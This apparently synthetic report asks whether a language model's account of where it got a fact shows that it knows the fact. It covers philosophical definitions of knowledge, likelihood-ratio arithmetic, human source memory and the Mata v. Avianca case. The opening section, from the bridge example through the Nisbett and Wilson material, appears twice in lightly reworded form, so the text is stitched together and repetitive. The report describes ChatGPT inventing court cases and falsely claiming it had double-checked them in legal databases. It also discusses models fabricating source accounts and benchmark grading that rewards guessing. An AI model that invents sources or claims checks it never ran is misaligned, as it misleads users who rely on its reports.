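# Does a Language Model's Account of Where It Got a Fact Show That It Knows the Fact?

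## What it means for a model to know a fact and to say where it came from

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and can then answer questions in ordinary prose. People ask these models for dates, names, legal rules and experimental results, and often go on to ask how the model knows. The model usually names a book or database, describes a search, or lays out a calculation, and it usually sounds as sure of this as it did of the answer. This report uses "account" to mean what a model says about how it obtained a fact.

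In an invented exchange, a user asks a model when the road bridge in a small town opened, and it answers 1911. The user asks how it knows, and it replies that it checked the county engineer's annual report for 1912. The model has no search tool and no documents in its context, so it cannot have checked the report, but the bridge may still have opened in 1911.

### Three questions in one

The town's records settle whether the bridge opened in 1911. The model's knowledge of this depends on whether it would give the same year tomorrow and in answer to a differently worded question, and whether it would do so by more than luck. Whether the model consulted the engineer's report is a separate question about what the model did.

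Whether a model's statement is true, whether the model knows the fact, and whether it describes its source accurately are separate questions. A model can give the correct date by chance. It can know a date and still make up a story about finding it in a report. It can also describe its source accurately but get the fact wrong because the source contained an error.

An answer's provenance is where it actually came from. An account is faithful if it describes the provenance correctly, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. Neither property guarantees the other. "I checked the 1912 report" is plausible, since a bridge that opened in 1911 would naturally appear in the next year's report, but it is unfaithful. A reply that the year came from billions of learned numbers, shaped by texts the model cannot list, might well be faithful but would tell the user almost nothing. An account is fabricated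 if the source, action or method it describes did not exist or played no part in producing the answer. "Fabricated" here does not imply an intent to deceive.

### What counts as knowing

As a working definition, a model knows a fact if the fact is true, the model states it consistently when the question is reworded, and its answers are not lucky guesses.

Inconsistency is the easiest failure to spot. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, but the disagreement among the answers is enough to show that the model was guessing.

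Agreement between a model's answers to reworded questions proves less than disagreement does, because a model can guess the same way every time. For example, a model that infers a scientist's nationality from the surname will answer consistently and often be right. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point to a partial remedy in work by Eden Biran and colleagues, who discarded facts that a model still got right when crucial parts of the input were removed. Those answers did not depend on the missing parts.

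Researchers define knowing a fact differently depending on their purpose. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, counted a name as known if the model produced it in response to any one of three differently built prompts. They wanted to be sure that names they classed as unknown really were missing from the model's memory. A generous test suits that purpose, but it is too generous as a definition of knowing. Even with this test, the small models they studied, with seven to eight billion parameters, recalled only about half of the names sampled from Wikipedia.

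Philosophers would add conditions, but they disagree about which. Fierro and colleagues compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge with the behaviour of models. On Crispin Sartwell's view, knowledge is simply true belief, but a belief has to cohere with the believer's other beliefs. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by Sartwell's standard the model does not know that they are. By a more pragmatic standard, which the paper derives from J. L. Austin, it does know this, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true nearly all the time and rarely misleads anyone. The working definition above is closer to Austin's because it requires answers to be stable under rewording but does not require the model to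 have reconciled every consequence of them.

The condition about luck responds to counterexamples that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. Until then, many philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief. In one case of this type, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and justified, yet he seems to have been lucky. Linda Zagzebski's response is that a knower must reach the truth through intellectual virtue, which roughly means that they reach it because they were aiming at it. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that this definition was the most popular, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing with it. It is an open question how to establish that a language model has intellectual virtue. Only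 11% of the philosophers thought that the models available at the time knew anything, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. Readers who also doubt that models know anything can replace "knows" with "reliably reproduces a truth" with little change in meaning.

One of the five definitions, which requires knowledge to be justified, deserves more suspicion here. Fierro and colleagues allow a model's own step-by-step rationale to serve as the justification, provided that somebody verifies the steps. The account is then part of what counts as knowing the fact, so it can hardly be independent evidence that the model knows it. The steps of a rationale may also all be correct and still have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. It seems better to keep accounts out of the definition of knowledge and ask how well they indicate whether a model knows a fact.

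### Memory, context and four kinds of account

A language model's answer can draw on parametric knowledge and context. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what the model can produce without a document, using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is the text available to the model when it answers: the question, any documents the user supplied, earlier turns of the conversation, and results from searches and other tools.

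Which store an answer came from can matter a good deal. Brink and colleagues recall a case in which an Air Canada chatbot confidently confirmed a refund rule for bereavement fares that did not exist, and the airline ended up liable. Had the company known where its chatbot's replies came from, it could have checked them against its official policy. Provenance does not settle truth, however. The same researchers found that a model may draw on the intended source and still answer wrongly. (They use "faithfulness" in another sense, for whether an answer respects the supplied text.)

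Accounts come in four kinds, and each has its own way of being false.

A model may name a particular textbook or court decision as the source it learned a fact from during training. A user can check whether that source exists and contains the fact. Establishing whether the model learned the fact from that source is much harder, because many texts shape the same weights and few users can inspect the training data.

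A model may cite a document, typically one that a search tool has just placed in its context. The reader can then compare the answer with the document. But the document can support the answer even if the model got it elsewhere, so a sound citation may still be an unfaithful account of where the answer came from.

A model's account of where it got a fact may describe an action, such as querying a database or running a program. This kind of account is the easiest to check because the software that lets a model act can also log its actions, and a query that isn't in the log didn't happen.

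A model may also account for an answer by giving a line of reasoning, as when it explains how it added two numbers. If the reasoning is valid, it can establish that the answer is right, even if the model guessed the answer first. But its validity doesn't show that the model reached the answer that way. To find that out, we have to compare the explanation with the model's internal computation.

### How far an account should move belief

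Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the model knows the fact by the probability of the same evidence if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds that the model knows the fact by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of the questions in some field, and it gives a confident account of where it got the answer for 95% of the answers it knows and 90% of those it doesn't. Out of 1,000 questions, it gives an account for 665 of the 700 it knows and 270 of the 300 it doesn't. The model therefore knows 665 of the 935 answers that come with an account, or 71%, so seeing an account raises the probability that it knows the answer by only about one percentage point.

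Suppose there is a check that known answers pass 80% of the time and unknown ones 20% of the time. The check might be looking for the cited report or asking the question again in a fresh conversation. Of the 1,000 answers, 560 known and 60 unknown ones pass, so the probability that an answer is known is 90% if it passes and 37% if it fails. The likelihood ratio for passing the check is 4, compared with about 1.06 for the account.

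This calculation does not include how good the account sounds. A vivid, fluent and modest-sounding account is no evidence that the model knows a fact if the model produces accounts that sound just as good for things it does not know.

Adding detail to a story can only lower the probability that the whole story is true or leave it unchanged. In the bridge example, again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that the date came from some county report, an 80% chance, if so, that it was the 1912 report, and a 50% chance, if that is also right, that the date was on page 14. The probability that the full story is true is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. But detail also makes a story easier to check. A person can look at page 14 of the 1912 report, whereas "this is well documented" is so vague that it could hardly turn out false. Until someone checks, the value of the detail depends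 on whether the model gives page numbers more often for facts it knows, and one should not assume that it does. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when an honest guess would be some time in autumn.

### People who know and cannot say how

A model may know a fact even if it cannot say where the fact came from. We do not require people to say where they learned a fact before we count them as knowing it, and there are good reasons not to.

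Human memories do not seem to carry labels that record their origin. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes and tests the source monitoring framework, an influential theory in psychology. According to this theory, people infer where a memory came from by looking at its features. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures can infer that it was probably on the radio. People also rely on what would make sense. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such inferences work well when the world matches people's expectations, but they can also produce a plausible source that the person never consulted.

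Garrison and colleagues gave 45 volunteers familiar word pairs, some complete ("Laurel and Hardy") and some missing the second word, which the volunteers had to supply. When the volunteers later misremembered where a word came from, they more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

People can remember a fact after forgetting where they learned it. Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994), in *Source Memory*, taught people 32 fictitious facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, each presented by a different stranger on a computer screen. Ten minutes later, young adults who had judged how believable the facts were could recall 93% of them. Complete recall of who had said what was so poor that the experimenters added a more lenient score. The strict score required getting the speaker's sex, race, age group, hat and glasses all correct, which is harder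 than remembering which friend recommended a restaurant. Still, some patients with amnesia also retain newly learned facts while forgetting where they learned them.

Philosophers call a version of this the problem of forgotten evidence. A woman learned long ago from a good encyclopaedia that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has since forgotten where she learned it. Almost everyone would say that she still knows it. This is a difficulty for theories that require a knower to be able to produce evidence now, since they threaten to imply that people don't know most of what we ordinarily say they know. Some defenders of these theories reply that the feeling of remembering is itself evidence. Others drop the requirement and hold that knowledge depends on how the belief arose and whether memory preserved it properly.

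Either way, a missing account is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. If, using the invented figures, accounts accompany 95% of known answers and 90% of unknown ones, they are missing from 5% and 10%, and an answer without an account has a 54% chance of being known. That is a bigger shift than the account itself produced, but the model is still more likely to know the answer than not. The result also depends on two very small rates. If they were 7% and 8%, the chance would be 67%, barely below the starting figure.

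So people often know something without being able to say how they know it, and they also explain their own thinking without knowing what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box.

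Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from existing theories about what usually causes what, and that they are right when the true cause is a plausible one. I think their best evidence is less famous than their stocking experiment.

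## What it means for a model to know a fact and to say where it came from

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and can then answer questions in ordinary language. People ask such models for dates, names, legal rules and the results of experiments, and often then ask how the model knows. The model typically replies by naming a book or a database, describing a search, or laying out a calculation, usually in the same assured tone as its answer. This report uses "account" to mean what a model says about how it obtained a fact.

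In an invented exchange, a user asks a model when the road bridge in a small town opened, and it answers 1911. When the user asks how it knows, it replies that it checked the county engineer's annual report for 1912. The model has no search tool and was given no documents, so it cannot have checked anything, but the date may still be correct.

### Three questions in one

The town's records settle whether the bridge opened in 1911. Whether the model knows this depends on how reliably it would give the same year, tomorrow or to a differently worded question, and on whether something better than luck explains its answer. Whether it consulted the engineer's report is a separate question about a past event.

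A model can state a true date by chance, without knowing it. It can also know a date but make up a story about finding it in a report. Or it can describe its source accurately and still get the fact wrong, because the document it read contained an error.

An answer's provenance is where it actually came from. An account is faithful if it describes the provenance correctly, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. Neither property guarantees the other. "I checked the 1912 report" is plausible, since a bridge that opened in 1911 would likely appear in the following year's report, but it is unfaithful. A reply that the year came from billions of learned numbers, shaped by texts the model cannot list, might well be faithful but would give the user almost no information. An account is fabricated if the source, action or method it describes did not exist or played no part in producing the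 answer. Calling an account fabricated does not imply an intent to deceive.

### What counts as knowing

As a working definition, a model knows a fact if the fact is true, the model states it consistently when the question is reworded, and its correct answers are not lucky guesses.

Inconsistency is the easiest failure to spot. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, but the differences between the answers are enough to show that the model was guessing.

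Consistent answers are weaker evidence that a model knows a fact than inconsistent answers are that it doesn't, because a model can guess the same way every time. For example, a model that infers a scientist's nationality from the surname will give the same answer when the question is reworded, and will often be right. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points to a partial remedy in work by Eden Biran and colleagues, who discarded facts that a model still got right without crucial parts of the input, since those answers didn't depend on what the question was about.

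Researchers adapt the definition of knowing to their purposes. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, counted a name as known if any one of three differently built prompts got the model to produce it. This generous test was right for their purpose, which was to make sure that names they classed as unknown really were missing from the model's memory, but it is too generous as a definition of knowing. Even with this test, the small models they studied, with seven to eight billion parameters, recalled only about half of the names sampled from Wikipedia.

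Philosophers would add conditions, but they disagree about which. Fierro and colleagues compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge with how models behave. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief, but that a belief must cohere with the believer's other beliefs. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by Sartwell's standard the model does not know that they are. By a more pragmatic standard, which Fierro and colleagues derive from J. L. Austin, it does know this, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true nearly all the time and rarely misleads anyone. The working definition above is closer to Austin's, since it requires stability under rewording but does not require the model to have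 worked out every consequence.

The condition about luck addresses a problem with the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which many philosophers held until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In one case of this type, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from his view. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet he seems merely to have been lucky. Linda Zagzebski responds that a knower must reach the truth through intellectual virtue, which means roughly that they reach it because they aimed at it. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and this view was the most popular, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing with it. How to establish intellectual virtue in a language model is an open question. Only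 11% of the philosophers thought that the models of the time knew anything, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. Readers who side with the philosophers can replace "knows" with "reliably reproduces a truth" throughout, with little loss of meaning.

One of the five definitions, which requires knowledge to be justified, deserves more suspicion than the others. Fierro and colleagues allow a model's own step-by-step rationale to serve as the justification, provided that somebody verifies the steps. But if the account is part of the knowledge, it can hardly be independent evidence of it. The steps may also all be correct and still have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. It seems better to leave accounts out of the definition of knowledge and ask how well they track knowledge.

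### Memory, context and four kinds of account

A model's answer can draw on parametric knowledge and context. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what the model can produce from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without any document in its input. Context is the text in the model's input when it answers, including the question, any documents the user has supplied, earlier turns of the conversation, and the results of searches and other tools.

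Which store an answer came from can matter a good deal. Brink and colleagues recall a case in which an Air Canada chatbot confidently confirmed a refund rule for bereavement fares that did not exist, and the airline ended up liable. Had the company known where its chatbot's replies came from, it could have checked them against its official policy. Provenance does not settle truth, however. The same researchers found that a model may draw on the intended source and still answer wrongly. (They use "faithfulness" in another sense, for whether an answer respects the supplied text.)

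Accounts come in four kinds, and each has its own way of being false.

A model may name a source from memory, saying it "learned this from" a certain textbook or court decision. A user can check whether that source exists and contains the fact. It is much harder to establish whether the model learned the fact from that source, because many texts shape the same weights and few users can inspect the training data.

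A model may cite a document, typically one that a search tool has just placed in its context. The reader can then compare the answer with the document. But a document can support an answer that the model got elsewhere, so a sound citation may still be an unfaithful account of where the answer came from.

A model may report an action, such as querying a database or running a program. This kind of report is the easiest to check because the software that lets a model act can also log what it does. If the log is complete and contains no query, the model did not make one.

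The account may also give a line of reasoning, as when a model explains how it added two numbers. This reasoning is both an argument that the answer is right and a description of how the model reached it. The argument can establish that the answer is right no matter who produced it or how, just as a proof is valid even if its author had already guessed the result. The description has to be checked against the model's internal computation, because the validity of the argument isn't evidence that the model followed it.

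### How far an account should move belief

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the model knows the fact, divided by the probability of the evidence if the model does not. Multiplying the prior odds that the model knows the fact by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence.

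Suppose, using invented figures, that a model knows the answers to 70% of the questions in some field, and that it gives a confident account of where it got its answer for 95% of the questions it knows and 90% of those it doesn't. Out of 1,000 questions, it gives accounts for 665 of the 700 it knows and 270 of the 300 it doesn't. The model therefore knows the answer in 665 of the 935 cases where it gives an account, or 71%. Seeing an account raises the probability that the model knows the answer by only about one percentage point, from 70% to 71%.

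Now suppose that known answers pass a check 80% of the time and unknown ones pass 20% of the time. The check might be looking for the cited report or asking the question again in a fresh conversation. Of the 1,000 answers, 560 known and 60 unknown ones pass, so the probability that the model knows an answer is 90% if the answer passes and 37% if it fails. The likelihood ratio for passing the check is 4, compared with about 1.06 for the account.

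This calculation does not include how good the account sounds. A vivid and fluent account is no evidence that the model knows a fact if the model produces equally vivid and fluent ones about things it does not know.

Adding detail to a story can only lower the probability that all of it is true, or leave it unchanged. In the bridge example, again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that the date came from some county report, an 80% chance, if so, that it was the report for 1912, and a 50% chance, if that is right too, that the date was on page 14. The probability that the full story is true is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. But a person can look at page 14 of the 1912 report, whereas "this is well documented" could hardly turn out false. Detail is useful when somebody checks it. Until then, its value depends on whether the model gives page numbers more often for facts it knows,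 and one should not assume that it does. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when an honest guess would be some time in autumn.

### People who know and cannot say how

A model may know a fact even if it can't say where the fact came from. Few people would conclude that someone doesn't know a fact just because that person can't say where they learned it, and research on memory suggests that this conclusion would be wrong.

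According to the source monitoring framework, a psychological theory that *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) draws on, people infer a memory's origin from its features. Memories do not seem to carry labels that record where they came from. If someone remembers a news story with sound but no pictures, they probably heard it on the radio. People also rely on what seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such inferences work well when the world matches people's expectations, but they can also produce a plausible source that the person never consulted.

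Garrison and colleagues gave 45 volunteers familiar word pairs, some complete ("Laurel and Hardy") and some missing the second word, which the volunteers had to imagine. The volunteers were later more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

People can remember a fact after forgetting where they learned it. Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994), in *Source Memory*, taught people 32 fictitious facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, each delivered by a different stranger on a computer screen. Ten minutes later, young adults who had judged how believable the facts were could recall 93% of them. Complete recall of who had said what was so poor that the experimenters added a more lenient score. The strict score required the speaker's sex, race, age group, hat and glasses to all be correct, which is harder than remembering which friend recommended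 a restaurant. Still, earlier studies had found the same separation in patients with amnesia, who can retain a newly learned fact but forget its source.

Philosophers call a version of this the problem of forgotten evidence. A woman learned long ago from a good encyclopaedia that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has since forgotten the encyclopaedia. Almost everyone would say that she still knows it. This is a problem for theories on which knowledge depends on evidence the knower can now produce, because they seem to imply that people know much less than we think. Some defenders of these theories reply that the feeling of remembering is itself evidence. Other philosophers drop the requirement and hold that knowledge depends on how the belief arose and whether memory preserved it properly.

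Either way, a missing account is weak evidence of ignorance. In the invented example, if accounts accompany 95% of known answers and 90% of unknown ones, they are missing from 5% and 10%, and the probability that the model knows an answer given without an account is 54%. The model is still more likely than not to know the answer, but a missing account changes the probability more than the presence of one does. The size of that change depends on two very small rates. If they were 7% and 8% instead, the probability would be 67%, slightly below the starting probability.

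People also do the opposite, and fluently explain their choices without knowing what caused them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The passers-by chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box.

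Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from ready-made theories about what usually causes what, and that they are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. Another of their experiments supports this more directly than the stockings experiment does. Students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, with or without certain descriptive passages, which made no difference to the scene's emotional impact. Students who had read the passages reported that the passages heightened the impact, and students who saw them only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same effect. An outsider with ordinary assumptions could therefore have given the same reports. Introspection in the strict sense means reporting an internal state because of that state, and the experiment showed no sign that the students were doing this.

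*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study pick the wrong targets for introspection. This objection has some force, since a shopper may be right that the last pair felt silkier without knowing why it did. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

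### Why an account costs a model little

People sometimes cannot say how they recalled a fact. In an example that Nisbett and Wilson borrow from George Miller, someone who is asked for their mother's maiden name, and then how they came up with it, usually replies, "I don't know, it just came to me." Language models give such replies less often, partly because of how developers train and grade them.

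Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights so that the model assigns high probability to the text in its training data. A sentence about the bridge changes the weights whether it came from an engineer's report or a forum post, and ordinary training adds no label to show which. If the model later names a source from memory, it has to generate the name the same way it generates any other text.

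Pretraining also makes some invention unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model is bad at judging those it has hardly seen. In a simplified setting, the rate of invention is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to invent at least 20% of them. The result applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their data, as they tend to after pretraining and before later training corrects their behaviour.

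Bibliographic details look much like birthdays in this respect. The researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university, and none had the title or the year right.

Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but ordinary grading favors guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, which beats the zero for abstaining however small *p* is. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. For example, a model that loses three points for each error does best to answer only when it is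 more than 75% likely to be right.

The group later measured the effect on four leading models of the time. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked them 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the more reliable version lower.

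It is reasonable to infer that developers have trained models to do well on such leaderboards, but the experiment does not test this. Extending the argument to invented sources takes one more small inference, because the benchmarks grade answers and not accounts of where they came from. If nobody grades the account, a model's score is the same whether it gives a false source or admits that it cannot tell where it got the answer.

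### Outputs like any other

Sarkar (2024) takes a more radical position in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the model runs again, predicting one word after another to satisfy the new request. A true explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or internal activity behind the original output. If the model cannot access this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and explanation together may well improve the answer, but the apparent explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism.

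Self-explanations are therefore "outputs like any other", with no more authority than the answers they accompany. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they explain, and finds even "rationalisation" too generous because it suggests that some reflection took place. The warning example is the New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. On this view, exoplanations can still help a person weigh an answer.

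When a current language model explains an earlier answer, it can draw on the internal states that go with the words of that answer. Those states contain information about where the answer came from. Brink and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read them, and it could tell answers from memory apart from answers from context with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1. But the classifier's success does not show that the model uses this information when asked how it knows.

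Several of the studies Sarkar cites found that models misdescribe the reasons for their outputs, but one found that models' explanations did about as well as LIME, a standard tool for showing which parts of an input influenced a result. Sarkar's argument, which is based on how models work, implies that their accounts of where an answer came from should be no more accurate than a well-informed outsider's guesses. Experimenters can test this by controlling whether an answer comes from a document or from memory and then asking the model which it was, or by tracing a calculation inside the model and comparing it with the model's description.

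## The lawyer who asked ChatGPT for its source, and why such answers persuade

The New York lawyer in Sarkar's example was Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years and said he had always worked in state courts. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and he asked ChatGPT for help. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca*, an order of 22 June 2023 that imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm.

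### How ChatGPT came to supply the cases

The firm's legal research service gave it only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and from relatives, and assumed that it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country hearing the lawsuit, then that bankruptcy does pause the time limit. It cited no cases. Schwartz asked it to "provide case law in support", then for "specific holdings in federal cases", then for more cases. In Castel's words, the chatbot "complied by making them up".

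Each of these prompts assumed that such a case existed instead of asking whether one did. The conclusion came first, and ChatGPT then produced authorities that supported it.

Schwartz never had the full text of any of these decisions. He quoted ChatGPT's excerpts in a brief that LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca submitted what Schwartz gave him, which was more text from ChatGPT.

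Schwartz had looked up *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the first case in the brief, and could not find it. At the hearing, he said he had thought that ChatGPT must be finding its cases somewhere, and that a missing one might be unpublished or hard to obtain. That would have been a sensible assumption about a search engine, which can only return documents that exist. Because he was wrong about where ChatGPT's answers came from, he explained away the best evidence he had that the case was not real.

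### The question and the reply

Schwartz also questioned ChatGPT about the cases and took screenshots. Reason's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) reproduces the exchange. He asked whether Varghese was a real case, and ChatGPT answered yes and gave the full citation. When he asked for its source, it apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. He then asked whether the other cases were fake. It replied that they were real and named the same two databases.

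Schwartz had asked where ChatGPT got the case, but it answered by saying where he could find it. It also said it had double-checked, which cannot have happened as described. Neither database has the case, so a real search would have found nothing. Even without a log of what ChatGPT did, we can tell that its account was fabricated.

Schwartz later said the cases had looked reliable because they had captions, the names of judges from the right places, detailed facts, and legal analysis that sounded authentic. A program that has learned from many real opinions can reproduce all these features of the text whether or not a court ever decided the case.

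The court record does not establish whether the exchange fooled Schwartz, because he gave conflicting accounts of when it took place. In an affidavit of 25 May, he said that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before submitting the cases. In a declaration of 6 June, he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions on 4 May, when he already suspected that Varghese was fake, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. The screenshots are undated. Castel found that these "shifting and contradictory explanations" undermined Schwartz's credibility and supported a finding of bad faith.

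*Mata* is therefore good evidence of how ChatGPT could answer a question about an invented source, but poor evidence of how much such an answer persuades the person who asked. If Schwartz's second version is true, the answer made him trust ChatGPT less.

### Why the reply was worth so little

ChatGPT said that all six opinions were real, but the lawyers later admitted that they were invented. One conversation cannot show how often ChatGPT does this, but if it nearly always says that invented cases are real, its "yes" is about as likely for an invented case as for a real one, and so barely raises the odds that a case is real.

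There is good reason to expect this, because Schwartz asked the same model that had produced Varghese, with the same weights, whether the case was real. If the earlier exchange was still in its context, that context also treated the case as genuine. No new information had been added that could correct the mistake. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true, and asking a model to confirm its own citation has much the same weakness.

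A "no" might have been more informative, but not conclusive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes that many studies have found models changing their answers when a user challenges them. A model that does this may also say that a real case is fake. Asking open questions about the details of a case in separate conversations is better, because the model cannot simply agree with what it said before.

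### What checking revealed

The checks that exposed the cases as fake all relied on sources other than ChatGPT. Varghese's citation, 925 F.3d 1339, points to page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, a series that prints the decisions of federal appeals courts. That page is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. The docket number, which a court assigns to each case, belonged to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that no party of that name had appeared there since the court's electronic records began in 2010.

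A careful reader could have found reasons to doubt the opinion without a database. It first describes a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then one by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight in Bangkok. Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish". The judges' names had reassured Schwartz, but one of the three judges belonged to another appeals court.

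The invented opinion in *Petersen v. Iran Air* cited itself as precedent, and its three identifying numbers led to three unrelated cases. It supposedly came from a federal court in the District of Columbia but referred to "the state courts of Washington", apparently confusing the capital with Washington State.

These citations were formatted correctly, but what they pointed to was wrong. The format follows rules that a model can learn from thousands of examples. But the volume and page where a case starts are arbitrary facts, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

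Checking that each case exists would have missed some of the errors. The Varghese opinion also cited real decisions, with correct names and numbers, that did not support it. For example, it quoted words that do not appear in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a Supreme Court case about an airline treaty. To catch an error like that, somebody has to open the source and look for the passage.

### How often invented material reaches a court

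Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and makes some exceptions for cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Inventions that no court noticed are missing, so the true number is presumably higher. The count also doesn't measure how risky using AI for legal research is, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without this problem. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

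The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but some of the decline may be due to people checking more carefully, and the totals do not separate the two causes. They also do not show how many of the people in these cases asked a chatbot for its source before filing.

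### Experiments on readers

Experiments can show more clearly than *Mata* whether explanations make people trust an answer. Most have tested explanations of why an answer is right rather than accounts of where the model got it. The two overlap in practice, since either way readers have to use the accompanying text to decide how much to trust the answer.

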